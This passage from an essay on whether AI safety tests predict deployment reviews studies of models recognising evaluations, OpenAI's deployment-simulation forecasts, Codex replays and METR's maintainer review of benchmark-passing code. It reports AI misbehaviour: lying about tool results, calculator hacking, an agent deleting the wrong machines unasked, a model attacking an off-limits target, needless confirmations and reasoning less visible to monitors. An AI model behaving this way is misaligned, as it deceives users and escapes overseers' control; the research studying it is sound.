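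In the coding scenarios, DISH beat the realism filter, one of the baselines, on every model, and the filter's win rate on GPT-5.5 was at most 1%. Critique refinement takes a lot of compute because it works on every action, not just those that fall below a threshold. It also relies on the tested model's own judgment of what looks realistic, which gives that model some influence over its own test, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a model exploiting this.

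They also repeated AISI's method with 50 real Claude Code tasks. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points, but neither change alone brought it to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. AISI's best model had picked out the test 62% of the time, a win rate of 38%. The newer models may be better at spotting a copied environment, or AISI's copy may have been more convincing. The two studies used different tasks and questions, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, AISI's near-chance result can't be assumed to hold for coding sandboxes in general.

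### Realism at the expense of the scenario

Ahlqvist and colleagues also let the auditor try many approaches over 235 turns instead of 30, at a similar cost. The most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios, but the worst behaviour found was more severe. Choosing between the two methods resembles choosing between debug testing and operational testing.

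More realistic sessions also tended to drift from the situation they were supposed to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the auditor's adherence to its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the tested model. When criticizing drafts, GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A few sessions ran out of turns on routine work before reaching the test. The win rates still rose in scenarios where the auditor kept to its instructions, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

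Anthropic noticed a related effect in *Petri 2.0*. Changes in that version moved opportunities for misbehaviour later in the session and surrounded them with ordinary content, and some models missed them. A coverage report that counts scenarios from the test plan would include even the sessions where the model missed the opportunity. It should count scenarios from the record of the run instead, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh do for forbidden tools.

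### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal signal for being in a test while leaving the prompt unchanged. Li and colleagues cite several, including work by Abdelnabi and Salem and by Hua and colleagues, in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. So *a* and *b* can differ. These results don't establish how much they differ for a particular agent, and a company that rents its model can't run this experiment.

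Researchers can also tell a model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, and it flatly refused 16.5% of the requests framed as real and 10.7% of those framed as hypothetical. They then gave harmful requests to 35 models. Average compliance was 18.0% for plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. This result doesn't fit the idea that models behave well only when watched. Most of the changes for individual models were too small to rule out chance. The models were also told about the grading, so they didn't have to recognise an evaluation themselves.

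A more direct check is to make the test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. That is reassuring for this model and task, but a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real, and a win rate of 32.8% may not make it that certain.

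Ahlqvist and colleagues found that scores for worrying behaviour rose with critique refinement for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the tested model is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The original version made this explicit, and every model refused to help. The refined version resembled ordinary shop software with an ordinary customer, and Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of sellers before stopping a turn later. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined sessions no longer pushed it into drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator.

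Sonnet 4.6 may have helped because it no longer suspected a test, or because the harm was harder to see. The experiment changed both at once. To isolate suspicion, a tester would have to remove an artificial feature unrelated to the request, such as an order number in an impossible format, and leave everything the customer says unchanged. If the refund agent then behaves differently, its earlier passes are weak evidence of how it will behave in the real shop. If its behavior stays the same, that feature didn't affect the result, though others may.

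### Realistic conversations in the wrong mix

Measures of realism score one conversation or one pair at a time, so they can't show that a suite has too many conversations of one kind. A tester who kept only the sessions that models judged to be real could make the imbalance worse. Sonnet 4.5 rated real harmful chats as less realistic than ordinary coding, so this filter would tend to remove attempted fraud and keep simple returns.

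Continuing real conversations, as OpenAI does in its simulations of deployment, makes a test much harder to recognise, but the result still depends on which conversations are chosen. Suppose the second retailer from the first section replays 3,000 real conversations, all about unopened items inside the return window. No model could identify them as artificial, but the measured failure rate would be about 1% for an agent that fails 23.1% of the time in that retailer's shop.

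## Sandbox forecasts compared with deployment

The most direct way to test a claim that an evaluation represents deployment is to predict a failure rate before release and measure it afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT. Most of their evidence is about ordinary chat, but they also tried the method on coding agents.

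### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. The researchers take conversations that real people had with the current model and have the next model continue them.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
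4. For each kind, the researchers fix a grader, which is a language model with set instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's later messages responded to the old model. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. One reply may not be enough to evaluate a refund agent, though. It could show the agent offering 640 dollars for the 64-dollar kettle, but not whether the agent would correct itself when the customer questioned the amount.

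Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to share their data, so the "real" rates cover only the remaining traffic. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

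Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader can't recognise a certain kind of lie, both the forecast and the measured outcome will omit it, and the two can still match perfectly.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers made them without knowing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results come from the second set, so those forecasts were blind but made after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

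These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
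| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Such errors were unusual, however. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the models, which for a true rate of 10 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

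The simulation predicted changes in harmful content better than OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which were chosen from real traffic because earlier models had answered them badly. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so they couldn't show a change. Counting smaller changes too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

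Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one takes even less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed counts, so a few large errors can outweigh many small improvements.

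In its summary, OpenAI emphasizes the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since these matter most to a decision about release. The simulation was closer than a forecast of "no change" for 8 of these 11 kinds, but for only 3 of the other 9. Emphasizing the 11 somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of "no change" is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them. Nobody knows before release which rates will change.

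The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The first set of forecasts, the only one made entirely before release, was closer than the hard-prompt estimates for 7 of 9 kinds, but chance could explain that lead. The improved set was closer for 8 of 9. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a fault in the hard-prompt estimates and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate. Correcting these errors favored the methods competing with the simulation, and in the final count the simulation was closer than the hard-prompt estimates for 6 of 9. Williams and colleagues publish all three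 versions, so readers can see how much the result depended on details of the analysis.

### Which gap caused the errors

A wrong forecast could result from an unrealistic simulation or from a change in what users ask. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Let *F* be the forecast, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, *O* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and *R* its real rate in use. Then

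R / F = (R / O) × (O / F)

R and O come from the same mix of conversations, so any difference between them comes from the environment, which is the gap earlier called poor imitation (s ≠ d). O and F come from the same environment but different conversations. Their ratio combines the other two gaps, wrong weights and missing kinds, so it can't be used to separate them.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. The two parts of the error can also cancel, as they did for the retailer whose sandbox gave the right failure rate by luck.

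OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive models in one chat product, released about three months apart, and people probably asked them for much the same things. The mix of requests reaching the second retailer's agent changed far more when a web form took over the simple returns.

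For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those months, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

### Coverage as a matter of sample size

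With this method, testers don't have to list the kinds of request in advance. If 5% of the refund shop's customers are gift recipients, a random sample of 2,000 real conversations will contain about 100 of them, even if no tester has thought of gifts. The sample also contains each kind of request in roughly the same proportion as in real use, so it supplies the operational profile. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that simulation largely reduces coverage to replaying enough conversations and detecting the misbehaviour in them. OpenAI adds in its summary that coverage then grows with computing power instead of with the effort of writing new tests.

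The first problem can be quantified. For their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers wanted any new kind of misbehaviour to appear at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, this is nearly certain for anything that happens more than about three times in 100,000. According to OpenAI's summary, its simulations can measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. The retailer could rule out only much higher failure rates. If it replayed 2,000 conversations without a failure, then by the 3/n rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 670.

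Detection is harder to measure. The calculation for GPT-5.4 assumes that the audit catches any new kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The audit found none, which is reassuring only if that assumption holds. To check the audit, the researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, and it would have revealed the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the period.

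Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause them, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. That would not help with new abilities, because old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. A shop that had just allowed its agent to change delivery addresses would have no record of customers trying to use it to redirect someone else's parcel. A shop launching its first agent would have only conversations with human staff to replay.

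The replays largely avoided the problem of models recognising a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replays as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. For the replays, *t* and *u* in the earlier formula for suspicion are therefore almost equal, and the gap nearly disappears.

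This result is expected because everything in a replay except the last reply is real. The result doesn't show that a sandbox with invented customers could do as well. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested even less often in the replays (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). A comment in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspicious in real use too.

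### Public conversations instead of private ones

Because outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private data and 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

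In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were two years older than the model. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. The worse results for agents' work are unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled a long job with tools.

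They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the auditing tool that invents its scenarios, the two rankings ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way. This agreement may not mean that both methods predict behaviour in deployment, since two tests can also agree because they share a bias. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly reflect common faults, such as overconfidence, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri was built to find. Nobody outside the other companies could compare either ranking with real use of those companies' models.

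### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation, and it isn't safe to let an unreleased model act on the live ones. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose runs with a complete record of the code's state. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 for the final turn, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

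They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original run, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call, including any temporary failures.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a closed container where the simulator could run commands that needed no network.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other conversations, as examples of what each tool returns.
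- Read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped when used alone.

The 49.5% figure warrants some caution because GPT-5.4 was both the tool simulator and the judge. The researchers also tuned the instructions for both roles over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more discerning. This may have removed the signs of simulation that this judge detects while leaving others that a different judge would catch. The researchers don't report a check by people or by another company's model.

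The agent's rate of misbehaviour matters more than whether its runs look real. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs with the simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the simulated tools didn't distort GPT-5.4's behaviour much. But a new model may call tools in ways that GPT-5.4 never did, which would leave the simulator with less to copy. All the users also worked at an AI company, so the result provides little evidence about how other people use coding agents.

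The retailer could use most of these aids because it has old conversations, the database records from the day of each conversation, and a log of the payment service's replies.

### Forecasts for later models

The method is meant to score each forecast after release, but this does not always happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model family, reports that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT because it had changed its simulation so much since making them. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in future.

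The check can take little extra work if the tester keeps the graders and the records. If the first retailer forecasts a failure rate of 1.72% and then grades 1,000 real conversations, it should find about 17 failures. If the sandbox had left out the gift recipients, the retailer would find about 46, far more than chance would plausibly explain.

The GPT-5.6 card reports results for Codex from both a conventional test and a simulation. OpenAI designed the conventional test to measure whether a model would overwrite a user's work while completing a task. The flagship GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and equally well on a combined measure that also counted finishing the task. The simulation, which replayed employees' coding work, predicted that serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, would be more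 frequent than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

In one real case, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. An evaluation of overwritten edits could easily miss this, because the mistake was in choosing which machines to delete. The replays could reveal this mistake even if nobody had listed it in advance.

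The simulation wasn't a completely independent forecast, though, because some of the replayed runs came from employees already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol itself, picked the simulated ending as the real one 42% of the time. This makes the simulation look somewhat less convincing than the 49.5% figure did, but the two figures are hard to compare because the judge and the tested model both changed.

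OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers. OpenAI published the card on the day it released the model, so the card couldn't include results from deployment.

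The monitor judges misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things there. Some of the 53% could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Graders' ability to detect failures can change with the model even when their instructions stay the same.

Astra's improvement looked much greater on a test that OpenAI built after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test gives a model extremely hard security exercises and places an easier target, which the model isn't supposed to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it didn't train the model for this test. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, says the gap was only two-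 to threefold in more realistic work environments. That is true when the model has the usual instructions about when to ask for confirmation: unwanted outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without those instructions, they fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, more than fivefold.

The size of an improvement depends on the test. A suite that gains a new test after every incident will cover past failures very well, and the newest model will often look best on those failures. For a customer who wants to know how much less often Astra would overstep in ordinary work, the 53% is a better starting point than the fall to zero.

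### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared a benchmark with real practice by changing only the grader. It replaced SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

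The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% figure is uncertain, because a sample of 47 fixes is compatible with a true approval rate from about 55% to 81%.

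The tests and the maintainers graded the same code on the same tasks, so the gap can't come from missing tasks or from tasks in the wrong proportions. The tests also erred mostly by passing changes that the maintainers rejected. When the maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which undermines any claim that the agent fixes bugs. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which undermines only the claim that maintainers can use the code as it is. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of these problems with style and conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what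 the models can do.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one still had a fault in its main function. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The reviewers estimated that each of the four submissions would take about 26 minutes to fix, so an agent can do much of the work even when its submission falls short of the maintainers' standard.

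The 18 tasks came from a field trial in which METR randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI on each piece of their own work. With the tools of early 2025, the developers were slower when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers the result slightly less surprising now that it has compared the tests with the maintainers' verdicts. The trial measured how fast people work with AI, which benchmarks of agents working alone aren't designed to predict. Pass rates don't include the time a developer spends reading, correcting and sometimes discarding an agent's code, or the time the retailer's staff would spend sorting out a refund that the agent got wrong.
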